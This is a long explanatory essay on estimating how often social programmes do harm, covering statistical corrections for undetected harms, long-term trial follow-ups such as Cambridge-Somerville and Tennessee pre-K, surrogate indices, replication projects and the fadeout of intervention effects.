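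Type S errors, significant results with the wrong sign, are much rarer in bigger trials. Gelman and Carlin find that they become a problem when power is below about 10%, and that at 80% power the rate is about one in a million. If the true benefit is 0.06 SD, a trial with a standard error of 0.077 SD, like the average school trial, has 12% power, but only about 2.5% of its significant results would have the wrong sign. In collections of such trials, undetected harms distort the count of harmful interventions far more than Type S errors do.

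### From a mean and a spread to a harm rate

To include the missed harms, a researcher can estimate how the true effects are distributed. Suppose they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The share of programmes with a true effect below zero is then

Φ(−*m*/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. If *m* is 0.06 SD, the average in the school trials, and *s* is 0.10 SD, the share is Φ(−0.6), or 27%.

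The estimates vary more than the true effects do, because each one also contains chance error. Their variance is the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the error, so the researcher subtracts the error variance to find how much the true effects vary. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.125 and each trial has a standard error of 0.075, then the standard deviation of the true effects is *s* = √(0.125² − 0.075²) = 0.10.

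In this example, 32% of the estimates would be negative and 5% would be significantly negative. Counting all the negative estimates would slightly overstate the true rate of 27%, while counting only the significant ones would understate it by a factor of more than five.

The estimated share of harmful programmes depends on the ratio of the mean effect to the spread of effects. With the same mean, a spread of 0.05 SD gives 12% and a spread of 0.20 SD gives 38%. The estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution. If a few large gains account for much of the spread, as they may in the school trials, a symmetrical curve implies harmful programmes that may not exist.

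### Correcting the crime prevention count

The same method works on the 645 crime prevention effects, even though only the counts in each category are available. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published estimate from Welsh and Rocque or anyone else. It uses *z*, the estimate divided by its standard error. An effect counts as harmful if *z* is below −1.96 and as desirable if it is above 1.96.

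1. The 22 harmful effects are 3.4% of the total. In a normal distribution, 3.4% of values lie more than 1.824 standard deviations below the mean, so mean − 1.824 × SD = −1.96.
2. The 232 desirable effects are 36.0% of the total, which puts the upper cut-off 0.359 standard deviations above the mean, so mean + 0.359 × SD = 1.96.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2.183 × SD = 3.92. The SD is therefore 1.796 and the mean is 1.315.
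4. Chance error in *z* has a variance of 1. Removing it leaves 1.796² − 1 = 2.225, so the true effects, measured in standard errors, have an SD of 1.49.
5. The share below zero is Φ(−1.315/1.49) = Φ(−0.88), or about 19%.

Dividing an effect by its standard error does not change its sign, so about 19% of the true effects are harmful, or about 122 of the 645. Welsh and Rocque counted 22. Roughly 100 of the uncounted harms would be among the 391 null results.

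This figure is uncertain even if the method is right. Chance alone could easily have produced 13 or 31 harmful results instead of 22, which would give 14% or 22%. The calculation also assumes that a result's sign did not affect whether the reviews included it. If the reviews missed half of the harmful results, the corrected share is 26%. But many of the studies were not randomised, which adds error that step 4 does not remove. If that error was as large as the sampling error, the share falls to 12%.

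### How sure the sign of one result is

van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, also removed the sampling variance from *z* statistics, using 23,551 medical trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They fitted a mixture of four normal distributions instead of one and subtracted 1 from the variance of each. The median trial had only 13% power to detect its true effect, and only 12% of trials reached 80%.

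An estimated 2% of significant results and 29% of non-significant ones have the wrong sign. For p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, the estimate is 5%. These figures are not harm rates, because the database does not record whether an outcome is good or bad for the patient. A wrong sign could mean that a treatment is better than it looked.

Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, defines the local false sign rate of a single result as the probability of getting the sign wrong if one had to call the effect positive or negative. Suppose that, given the data, an effect has a 95% chance of being negative, a 3% chance of being exactly zero and a 2% chance of being positive. The best guess is negative, so the local false sign rate is 3% + 2% = 5%. The more familiar local false discovery rate, the probability that the effect is exactly zero, is 3%.

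In the crime prevention example, a study that just reached significance on the harmful side has a local false sign rate of 13%, while one that just reached it on the beneficial side has a rate of 2%. The two p-values are the same, but most of these programmes help, so a harmful result is more likely to be a fluke. If a study's estimate is exactly zero, there is still a 31% chance that its programme is harmful. The average chance of harm over all the studies is again 19%.

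The same reasoning improves each effect estimate by pulling it towards the average for its group, a method statisticians call shrinkage. For the study that just reached significance on the harmful side, shrinkage moves the estimate from 1.96 standard errors below zero to about 0.94 below. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, found that an estimate just significant at the 5% level can be expected to overstate the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

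Publication bias makes this harder. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, studied 326,060 results from the abstracts of medical papers. Significant results were between 7 and 25 times as likely as others to appear there. They therefore used only results with a *z* of at least 2.1 in either direction and estimated the rest of the distribution from those. For a trial with a *z* of −2.22, they estimated a 90.7% to 97.5% probability that the sign is right. The intervals are much wider near zero, where the missing results would be and where most of the hidden harms are.

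### Programmes that do nothing

A single normal curve cannot represent a group of programmes with exactly zero effect. If a fifth of the 645 programmes had zero effect, they would produce about 3 of the 22 harmful results and 3 of the 232 desirable ones by chance, and the curve would have to fit the remaining results. The table repeats the calculation for larger groups.

| Share with exactly zero effect | Average of the other effects, in standard errors | Harmful share of all programmes |
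|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 19% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 14% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 9% |
| 60% | 9.3 | 3% |

Every row fits the three counts perfectly, so the counts cannot determine which is right. The last row is hard to believe because few social programmes have effects nine times as large as their standard errors. The 40% row implies that about 28% of the studies had at least 80% power, more than twice the share that van Zwet and colleagues found in medicine. Crime studies may differ from medical trials, but this is some reason to prefer the first two rows.

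As Stephens notes, the statistician John Tukey thought the effects of any two treatments always differ "in some decimal place". If 40% of the programmes had tiny effects instead of none, half of them good and half bad, the trial results would look the same, but the harmful share would rise from 9% to 29%. Chen and colleagues similarly note that replacing the cluster of exact zeros in their analysis with a cluster of effects very close to zero would leave most of their results unchanged, but could change the probability that an estimate has the right sign.

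### The smallest harm that counts

The difference between no effect and a harm of a thousandth of a standard deviation (SD) should matter little to anyone choosing a programme. One remedy is to set a smallest effect of interest, below which a harm does not matter in practice, and count only larger harms. In the earlier example, with a mean of 0.06 SD and a spread of 0.10 SD, the share harmed by more than *d* is Φ(−(*d* + 0.06)/0.10).

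| Smallest harm that counts | Share of programmes |
|---|---|
| Any harm at all | 27% |
| 0.05 SD | 14% |
| 0.10 SD | 5% |
| 0.20 SD | 0.5% |

If effects smaller than 0.05 SD in either direction count as negligible, 14% of programmes do harm, 54% do good and 32% do neither.

Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, apply a similar idea to individual studies. They argue that people worry about Type S errors because they doubt that effects are ever exactly zero, and that it is more coherent to test against a minimum effect. A researcher would then call a programme harmful only if the data ruled out anything better than, say, −0.05 SD. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman called the concept of Type S errors "not perfect" but a step forward, and said he would not typically use the tools himself because he does not want to summarise results by statistical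 significance.

Testing against a minimum effect still requires large samples. Even the ordinary test against zero needs about 12,500 individually randomised people to have an 80% chance of detecting a harm of 0.05 SD. Most trials are much smaller, so the share of programmes beyond the threshold has to be estimated from a fitted distribution.

The threshold should depend on the outcome and the cost. A rise of 0.05 SD in deaths matters more than a fall of 0.05 SD in test scores. If a programme uses money that would otherwise have bought a gain of 0.02 SD, it is worthwhile only if it produces a larger gain, and 34% of programmes in the example would not.

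The 645 crime prevention effects cannot show how often harm exceeds a threshold like this, because the fit measured them in standard errors. A harm of one standard error is much larger in a study of 60 teenagers than in a study of 8,000 prisoners. A coder who wants such a rate should therefore record both the effect size and its standard error for every study, as Stephens's method requires.

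## How often long-term follow-ups changed the sign of a trial's result

Most of the trials used to estimate the rates so far measured outcomes soon after the programme ended. A programme that helps at one year may do harm at twenty, or the reverse, so these short-run rates apply to longer horizons only if signs tend to stay the same. A few trials have run long enough to test this, and in one of them the sign of the result changed twice.

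### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in 1935 to test whether a steady adult friend could keep boys from poor families out of crime. Psychologists rated 650 boys aged 5 to 13 on 142 characteristics, including health, aggressiveness and home life, and matched them in pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got the programme. From 1939 to 1945, paid counsellors visited the treated boys about twice a month, for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their parents. The control boys received no special services. In 1942 the staff dropped 72 pairs because of wartime shortages, leaving 506 boys.

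*Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) gives the results of each follow-up. By 1948, 96 boys in the treatment group had appeared in court, compared with 92 controls, and the treatment group had faced more charges (264 against 216). By 1956, 107 treated boys and 95 controls had been convicted of a serious crime, but the treated boys had fewer convictions in total (315 against 344). None of these differences was statistically significant, so eleven years after the programme ended, its evaluators had good reason to think it had had no effect.

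Joan McCord came to a different conclusion in the late 1970s, when the men were in their forties. Men from the treatment group were significantly more likely to have died before 35, and to have symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness, a stress-related disorder and a low-prestige job. Among men who had committed a crime, those from the treatment group were also more likely to have committed another. According to Northeastern University, where the study is now based, the treatment group did not do better on any outcome.

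There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The finding on repeat crime compares only men who had already offended, a subgroup the coin toss did not balance. The control boys also started out slightly better off on 19 of 20 characteristics, so some of the later gap may have been there from the start. Chance would produce a split that lopsided in the controls' favour much more often than the once in 50,000 times expected if the characteristics were independent, because problems such as poverty and trouble at home tend to go together.

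McCord's explanation was that boys encouraged each other to misbehave at summer camp. But counsellors chose who went to camp, so these boys may already have been the most likely to get into trouble. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still reports support for the peer explanation.

In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) next searched death records for the men and found that, 72 years after the programme, 446 of the 506 had died and 42 were alive. In the 235 pairs where they could trace both men, 220 treated men and 210 controls had died, a relative risk of 1.05 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11). They concluded that the harm to mortality seen in middle age had not persisted.

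The verdict has therefore gone from no effect to harm and back to no effect, but the estimates did not return to where they started. The treatment group's results were mixed in 1948 and 1956, clearly worse than the controls' in the 1970s and slightly worse in the death records. The count of deaths is a weak test because nearly all men born in the 1920s and 1930s would be dead by 2017 with or without treatment, which pushes the relative risk towards 1. The death rate at a given age is a better measure. It was about 18% higher in the treatment group, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher, so the result is null but leans towards harm.

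The last follow-up also covered only deaths. The researchers are now studying the men's lifetime criminal records. Until they finish, a coder could mark the programme as harmful at thirty years, with medium confidence, and as unresolved at seventy-two years.

### Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme

Tennessee offers a year of free schooling to four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites had more applicants than places, and researchers at Vanderbilt University arranged for the sites to offer places by lottery. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior*, followed 2,990 of the applicants to sixth grade, when most were about 12.

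At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the children who had places were ahead, especially in literacy. Most of that lead had disappeared by the end of kindergarten. From third grade on, the control children did better on the state's tests.

| Test | Third grade | Sixth grade | Sixth grade, per child who attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or English | −0.06 SD (not significant) | −0.13 SD | −0.24 SD |
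| Mathematics | −0.12 SD | −0.18 SD | −0.33 SD |
| Science | −0.10 SD | −0.13 SD | −0.25 SD |

The first two columns of results compare everyone offered a place with everyone who wasn't. About 87% of the first group attended, but so did 34% of the second, mostly because places opened up later. The offer therefore changed attendance for only about 53% of the children. Dividing by 0.53 gives the last column, the effect on children who attended because of the offer.

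By sixth grade, 27% of the children offered places in the programme had a disciplinary offence on record, compared with 23% of the controls, and 12% were in special education, compared with 8% of the controls. The groups did not differ in how many children had repeated a grade.

Missing data is unlikely to explain the results. Sixth-grade scores were available for about 87% of the children, and the share missing differed between the groups by less than two percentage points. When the researchers estimated the missing values, the test results barely changed, although the effects on special education and serious offences shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Durkin and colleagues later corrected two supplementary tables in which they had coded the treatment variable backwards, but the test-score estimates came from a different model.

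The evidence for the early gain is weaker because it comes from 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to extra testing, and in the first year only 24% of parents agreed. But the children in this sample who were offered places were also behind by sixth grade, by 0.08 to 0.11 SD, so the change of sign does not come from comparing different samples.

Critics in *The Hechinger Report*, an education news site, objected that many control children had probably gone to other good preschools. The Vanderbilt team called this factually incorrect in *Response to The Hechinger Report* (2022), citing its interviews with parents. Of 306 children who did not attend the programme, about a third were in Head Start or private centres and 63% were at home or in another home-based arrangement, so the main comparison was with home-based care.

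*One Swallow Does Not a Summer Make*, by Steven Barnett of the National Institute for Early Education Research, accepts the results but suggests that the elementary schools may be to blame. Children left the programme ahead of their peers but were more likely to be in special education in kindergarten, so the schools may have treated them badly. Durkin and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the special education gap, that staff had an extra year to identify these children. The dispute matters to other states deciding whether to expect the same outcome, but the sign for Tennessee is the same either way, because children offered a place ended up behind.

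The sixth-grade result may also change with longer follow-up. Weiland, Bassok and colleagues (2022), in *What does the Tennessee pre-K study tell us about public preschool programs*, agree that the programme did worse than the alternatives, but note that most studies following preschool children into adulthood find more schooling and higher earnings, even where test scores converged in between. A high-school follow-up in Tennessee ran from 2021 to 2025, after the pandemic had closed schools, and the team mainly studied the effects of that disruption. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* (2021) lists no publication later than the sixth-grade paper.

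The programme has since changed. Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that the early results contributed to a 2016 state law meant to raise the programme's quality. Long follow-ups often have this drawback, because the programme may have changed by the time researchers know the sign of its effect.

### Trials that improved, faded or held steady

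In the 1990s the Moving to Opportunity experiment offered randomly chosen families in high-poverty American housing projects vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Adults who moved became healthier and happier, but follow-ups repeatedly found no effect on the earnings or employment of adults and older children, so the experiment seemed to have failed economically.

Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) used tax records in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* and found that children who moved to better neighborhoods before they were 13 were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. Those who moved as adolescents did slightly worse than if they had stayed, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives. According to a summary by the research group Opportunity Insights, nobody could have found the gains sooner because the younger children were only then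 reaching working age. The earlier null results were correct for the people they covered, but they left out the group that would benefit most.

Evidence from public housing demolitions also supports the positive sign. Chyn (2018), in *Moved to Opportunity*, studied children whose families had to leave when the authorities demolished their buildings. As adults, they were 9% more likely to have a job than children from similar buildings left standing, and they earned 16% more. The demolitions were not randomised, but they moved even families who would never have applied for a voucher.

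The earnings gain from cash grants in Uganda faded but did not become a loss. In 2008 the government gave groups of young adults about $400 a person to start skilled trades. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez found that after four years the recipients earned 38% more than the control group. After nine years the control group had caught up on earnings and employment, though the recipients still owned more assets and were more likely to practise a skilled trade. A coder who counts the total effect over nine years would still record a benefit.

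Researchers in Kenya phased in deworming pills school by school from 1998. Early results showed better attendance but no improvement in test scores. Twenty years later, Joan Hamory, Edward Miguel and colleagues reported that people who had received two or three more years of treatment as children had 13% higher hourly earnings and spent 14% more. The effect was still positive, but its size is disputed. A Cochrane review of deworming trials found little or no average effect on growth or school performance, which makes a large gain in adult income surprising.

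Studies of Head Start disagree about the sign of its long-term effects. In its one large randomised trial, children gained in literacy and language, but the gains had disappeared by the end of kindergarten. David Deming compared siblings and found that those who had attended did better as adults, even though their test scores had converged with their siblings'. When Pages and colleagues followed the same families for longer, the adult benefits shrank, and in more recent cohorts the siblings who had attended mostly did worse. Parents chose which child to enrol, so the sibling results are less secure than the trial's.

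| Trial | Sign at first measurement | Sign at last follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge-Somerville | Null for crime, 3 years after the programme | Null for deaths, 72 years after; harm to health and work at about 30 years |
| Tennessee pre-kindergarten | Positive for early skills | Negative for tests and behaviour, sixth grade |
| Moving to Opportunity, moved before 13 | Too young to have earnings | Positive for college and earnings |
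| Moving to Opportunity, moved as adolescents | Null for earnings | Slightly negative |
| Uganda business grants | Positive for earnings | Null for earnings, positive for assets, 9 years |
| Kenya deworming | Positive for attendance | Positive for earnings, 20 years |
| Head Start trial | Positive for literacy and language | Null by the end of kindergarten |

Only the Tennessee trial went from a clear benefit to a clear harm. But this table can't give a base rate, because the trials in it are well known partly for what their follow-ups showed.

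### How these trials came to have long follow-ups

Some follow-ups were part of the original plan. Cabot wanted to study how boys develop over their lives, and his late wife's foundation paid for the first two follow-ups. The law that created Moving to Opportunity required a long-term evaluation. The Vanderbilt team set out to follow the children in its trial through school, using state records that cost little to collect.

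Other follow-ups depended on earlier results. Welsh and colleagues searched the death records to see whether the harms McCord found had persisted, and might not have done so if McCord had found nothing. Chetty and colleagues returned to Moving to Opportunity after separate research suggested that each childhood year in a better area raises adult earnings. The Uganda and Kenya studies had shown striking early benefits, which makes it easier to persuade a funder to pay for another survey.

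Favoring trials with striking early results for follow-up can make sign changes look rarer than they are, because a large early effect must shrink more before it turns negative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 trials have striking early results, and that 5% of those and 20% of the other 900 eventually change sign. The true rate is 18.5%. If researchers follow half of the striking trials but only 2% of the others, they will see about 6 changes in 68 trials, a rate of 9%.

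A follow-up that overturns a well-known result attracts more notice than one that confirms it, which creates a bias in the opposite direction, as in lists of famous backfires.

Researchers also face some pressure not to report harm. Two of the Vanderbilt researchers, Dale Farran and Mark Lipsey, wrote in a comment published by Straight Talk on Evidence that the reviewers of their first submission were pre-kindergarten advocates who repeated criticisms from their own blogs word for word. Another journal later accepted the paper after the team wrote 17 single-spaced pages of replies to reviewers. Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback* describes how McCord received hostile phone calls and people yelled at her in public. Both teams published anyway, but other researchers may have given up.

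### Looking at a whole field

Preschool is the field that comes closest to allowing a less selective count. Weiland and colleagues report more than 70 reasonably good evaluations since the 1960s. Barnett says no other study, randomised or not, has found Tennessee's pattern of early gains followed by growing losses. Taken at face value, these claims imply one reversal in more than 70 evaluations, or about 1.4%.

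The denominator of 70 is too large, however, because it includes evaluations that could not have detected a reversal. The most common design for measuring the immediate effects of state programmes compares children just old enough to have attended last year with children just too young. It cannot measure later effects, because the younger children then attend the programme themselves. If we assume that 20 of the 70 evaluations followed children for as long as Tennessee's did, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval from nearly zero to 25%.

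The count of sign reversals may be too low. Most long follow-ups compare children whose parents enrolled them with children whose parents didn't, and parents who enrol a child tend to have advantages that help the child later. This could make a small long-run harm look like a benefit. The only randomised study of a statewide programme, in Tennessee, avoids this bias, and it found harm. Barnett replies that an earlier non-randomised study in Tennessee had found the same pattern, which suggests that weaker designs can detect a reversal when there is one.

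The opposite change may be more common. Among children who applied by lottery to Boston's preschools, one study found no difference in test scores by third grade, and the estimate for mathematics was slightly negative. For an earlier group of Boston applicants, Weiland and colleagues cite positive effects lasting into early adulthood. These are different children, so this is not a follow-up of one trial, but it is a reason not to code a programme as useless merely because test scores have converged.

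### Predicting the long-run sign from short-run measures

Researchers who cannot wait twenty years sometimes use a surrogate, an early measure used in place of a later outcome, such as test scores at age five instead of earnings at thirty. If surrogates reliably predicted the sign of the long-run effect, researchers could use the large collections of short trials to estimate long-run sign-error rates with almost no extra work.

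Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several surrogates into one, the surrogate index. The researcher uses an older data set that contains both the short-run measures and the long-run outcome to estimate a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures, and applies it to everyone in the new trial. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-run effect. In a test on a Californian job-assistance programme, six quarters of employment data were enough to predict its average effect on employment over nine years.

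The method assumes that the programme affects the long-run outcome only through the measures in the index, and that the past relationship between those measures and the outcome still holds. Suppose a gain of 1 SD in early test scores goes with $2,000 more in annual earnings. A preschool that raises scores by 0.2 SD would then be predicted to raise annual earnings by $400. If it also makes children more likely to be suspended from school, and this lowers their annual earnings by an average of $500, the true effect is a loss of $100. An index that included behaviour might have detected this loss, but only if the change in behaviour showed up early. In Tennessee the gap in school rule violations grew each year, so an index built at the end of pre-kindergarten would have missed most of it.

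The best-known case of a surrogate with the wrong sign comes from medicine. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats predicted sudden death. Researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first confirmed that the drugs suppressed the beats. But 63 of the 755 patients then given one of two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo. The correlation was real, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways.

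Such cases are memorable, which makes them poor evidence of how often reversals happen. Technology companies can provide better evidence because they have records of every test. Vickie Zhang, Michael Zhao, Anh Le and Nathan Kallus studied 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which the company showed different versions of its service to randomly chosen users. In about 95% of the tests, a surrogate index built from the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as measuring the effect directly at day 63.

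The sample is free of the selection that affects famous trials, but the 95% counts two null results as agreement even if the true effect is negative, so it doesn't measure agreement on sign. If 90% of the tests were null at both dates, a rule that always predicted "null" would agree 90% of the time without any information about sign. The horizon is also only nine weeks, and the index used early values of the same measure it was predicting. The result is reassuring about small product changes with quick effects, but it offers much less support for predicting a child's earnings from a kindergarten test.

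### How few trials last for decades

Adrien Bouguen, Yue Huang, Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel reviewed development trials in 2019 and found that relatively few had been evaluated over the long run, although many more could be. Few trials of social programmes have follow-ups at 10 years, and very few at 20. Those with follow-ups at 50 years include Cambridge-Somerville, which Welsh and colleagues believe is the longest assessment of any preventive intervention, and Perry Preschool, a small Michigan programme that began in 1962. Researchers interviewed the Perry participants again in their mid-fifties.

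Two trials are too few to estimate how often long-term follow-ups change the sign of a result. Even if neither had changed sign, the true rate could be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit down to 5% would take about 60 trials with no change, and whoever chose them for follow-up would have to do so before seeing the early results. School, tax and death records now make this affordable, because researchers can trace participants without finding them in person. A funder could draw 60 trials at random from a registry of the early 2000s and have twenty-year results within a few years, provided the original teams had kept participants' names and asked for their consent.

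## What decline effects and fadeout say about sign

Few trials have followed people for decades, but researchers know much more about the first few years, when effects usually shrink. "Shrinking" can refer to either a decline effect or fadeout. In a decline effect, the *estimate* shrinks as researchers run more studies, usually with new people each time. In fadeout, the effect itself shrinks in the same people over time.

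Suppose a reading programme raises scores by 0.25 SD in its first trial. If another trial with new pupils finds a gain of only 0.10 SD, that is a decline effect, and the original estimate was probably too high. If researchers retest the original pupils two years later and find that their lead has dropped to 0.10 SD, that is fadeout, and the original estimate may have been right.

An effect can keep halving forever without crossing zero, so neither decline effects nor fadeout is a sign error in itself. But a separate harm can more easily outweigh a smaller benefit.

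### Why early estimates shrink

The psychologist Jonathan Schooler took up the decline effect after one of his own findings got weaker. In 1990 he and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who described a bank robber's face in words were then worse at picking him out of a line-up. When a journal arranged for many laboratories to repeat the study, Schooler (2014) called it a win either way, because success would support his finding and failure would support the decline effect. Describing the face had cut correct identifications by 25 percentage points in the original experiment. In the repeat studies, the drop was 16 points when people wrote the description after a 20-minute delay, as in the original, and 4 points when they wrote it straight away. Both effects were smaller than the original but had the same sign.

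Some scientists attribute the decline effect to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Schooler listed this as one of several possible explanations, along with publication bias and more rigorous methods in later studies, but noted that it would not explain why effects typically decline in a straight line. He added that nobody could test it while failed studies stayed unpublished, and proposed a public database of all results.

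Regression to the mean can make an effect appear to shrink when the programme has not changed. If a programme has a true effect of 0.10 SD and its trials have a standard error of 0.10 SD, an estimate must be at least 0.196 SD from zero to be significant. About 17% of the trials will find a significant benefit, and their average estimate will be 0.25 SD. If journals publish only those trials, later trials that report everything will find 0.10 SD on average. A repeat of the same size will also give a negative estimate 16% of the time by chance, which can look like a reversal. With six times as many people, that happens less than 1% of the time.

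Selection of this kind lets through few harmful programmes. In the earlier example, where true effects averaged 0.06 SD with a spread of 0.10 SD, 27% of programmes did harm. Suppose each programme has one trial with a standard error of 0.075 SD, and people hear only about the significant benefits. The programmes they hear about would have an average estimate of 0.22 SD and an average true effect of 0.16 SD, so replications would show a clear decline, but only about 1% would be harmful.

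Effects can also shrink because a large programme is harder to run well. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* (2026) reports a trial of a well-established support programme with 2,528 students in two disadvantaged urban school districts. The overall effect on graduation was small and not significant. It varied between sites and over time, along with the timing and quality of delivery.

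Bad delivery weakens a benefit without reversing it, unless the programme also does harm that doesn't depend on delivery. Suppose tutoring raises scores by 0.10 SD, but pupils miss regular lessons to attend, which lowers their scores by 0.04 SD. The net gain is 0.06 SD. If hurried tutors in a national version achieve only 30% of the original benefit, the net effect is 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01 SD.

### What the replication projects found

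In the best-known replication project, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. About 97% of the original studies had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The average effect, measured as a correlation (*r*, from −1 to 1), fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

In the newest large project, which covers more fields, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*) attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. The typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

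| Result of the replication | Share of papers | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, same pattern as the original | 49.3% | 55.1% |
| Not significant | 40.4% | 35.8% |
| Significant, opposite pattern | 9.7% | 8.8% |

The median effect fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications, a slightly steeper fall than in earlier projects, where effects shrank by about half. Between 49% and 90% of the papers had a replication with the same sign, depending on the signs of the non-significant results.

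The 9.7% with the opposite pattern matters most here. If none of the original effects existed, chance would produce a significant result in the opposite direction only 2.5% of the time. Some of the reversals may reflect real differences between places or decades. For example, Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone replicating it today has to choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country. They also warn that replications can contain mistakes.

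The 9.7% is not a sign-error rate for programmes, because many of the claims were not about interventions and a claim about the order of several groups has no single sign. It does suggest that replications of published social science findings produce roughly one significant reversal for every five confirmations.

Tyner and colleagues began with a random sample of papers, which is better than a list of famous failures, but whether a replication went ahead depended on cost and on finding a willing team. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started on 198 and finished 164. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions of success.

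For a while it seemed that better methods might prevent the shrinkage. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023), including Schooler, described 16 new findings from four laboratories that used large samples and preregistration (publicly recording hypotheses and planned analyses in advance). They reported that 86% of replications were significant in the expected direction, and that effects replicated by a different laboratory were 97% of their original size.

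*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction followed a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer and an investigation of more than seven months, according to Jessica's blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the authors misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test and wrongly said they had preregistered the measures and analyses behind the title's claim. They also chose outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data, and reported both incompletely. The retraction does not mean that the 16 findings were false, but the 97% is no longer usable as evidence that careful research avoids decline effects.

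An effect can decline without changing sign relative to zero and still produce a sign error relative to another programme. Suppose a school chooses a programme with a published effect of 0.25 SD over one that reliably delivers 0.15 SD. If the chosen programme's true effect is 0.10 SD, the pupils do better than they would have with no programme but worse than with the alternative.

### How fast effects fade

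*Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2020) reviews the evidence from education and concludes that some fadeout is normal. One of its examples is Building Blocks, a mathematics curriculum for preschoolers, tested with 834 children in 30 schools in Buffalo and Boston. At the end of preschool, children who had used it were 0.63 SD ahead. By the end of first grade they had kept about 40% of that lead, and by fourth grade almost none. Both groups kept learning, but the control children learned faster and caught up.

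*Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) combined 86 randomised trials with 56,662 participants, from infants to adolescents. When two programmes differed in their initial effects, about 45% of the difference remained after 6 to 12 months and 18% after one to two years. Social and emotional skills persisted at a similar rate to academic ones at 6 to 12 months, though some researchers had expected them to last longer.

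Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, used the same collection of trials to look for a type of programme whose effects did not fade, and found none. The features they tested, such as the children's age and whether parents took part, explained little of the variation. Of 199 effects larger than 0.20 SD, only 37 had not shrunk a year later. To forecast an effect 6 to 12 months after a programme ends, they multiply the initial effect by 0.46 and add 0.06 SD, so a gain of 0.30 SD becomes about 0.20 SD.

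*Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) analyses 29 American programmes with follow-up into adulthood. The table gives average effects in standard deviations (SD). The prediction interval is the range that would contain the true effect of a new, similar programme about 95% of the time.

| | End of programme | 6–12 months | 1–2 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
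| Watts and colleagues: skills measured the same way each time | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.07 | About 0.10 |
| Hart and colleagues (2025): one average per programme | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 (adults) |
| Hart and colleagues (2025): every outcome counted separately | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 (adults) |
| Prediction interval for the row above | −0.35 to 0.65 | −0.24 to 0.45 | −0.18 to 0.44 | −0.13 to 0.35 |

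The averages stay positive throughout. The intervals extend below zero at every stage, so some programmes probably do harm, but the intervals do not shift downwards over time. Applying the earlier formula Φ(−*m*/*s*) to the averages and spreads behind the last two rows gives an estimate of how many studies have a negative true effect: 27% at the end of the programme, 25% at 6 to 12 months, and 16% both at one to two years and in adulthood. Hart and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it is rough, since fewer studies measured the middle stages and a normal curve may not fit. Still, these estimates give no reason to think that fading usually turns benefits into harms.

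The later averages may be too rosy. Watts and colleagues note that studies with longer follow-ups had larger effects to begin with.

### Effects that come back

An effect that has faded can also return. Bailey and colleagues call a return in the same domain "re-emergence". They call a later benefit in a different domain, such as earnings after test scores have converged, "emergence". Their example of re-emergence is Fast Track, a programme for first-grade boys with conduct problems. It reduced aggression in primary school, but by middle or high school most of its effects had disappeared for all but the highest-risk boys. Some had reappeared when researchers assessed the participants in their mid-twenties.

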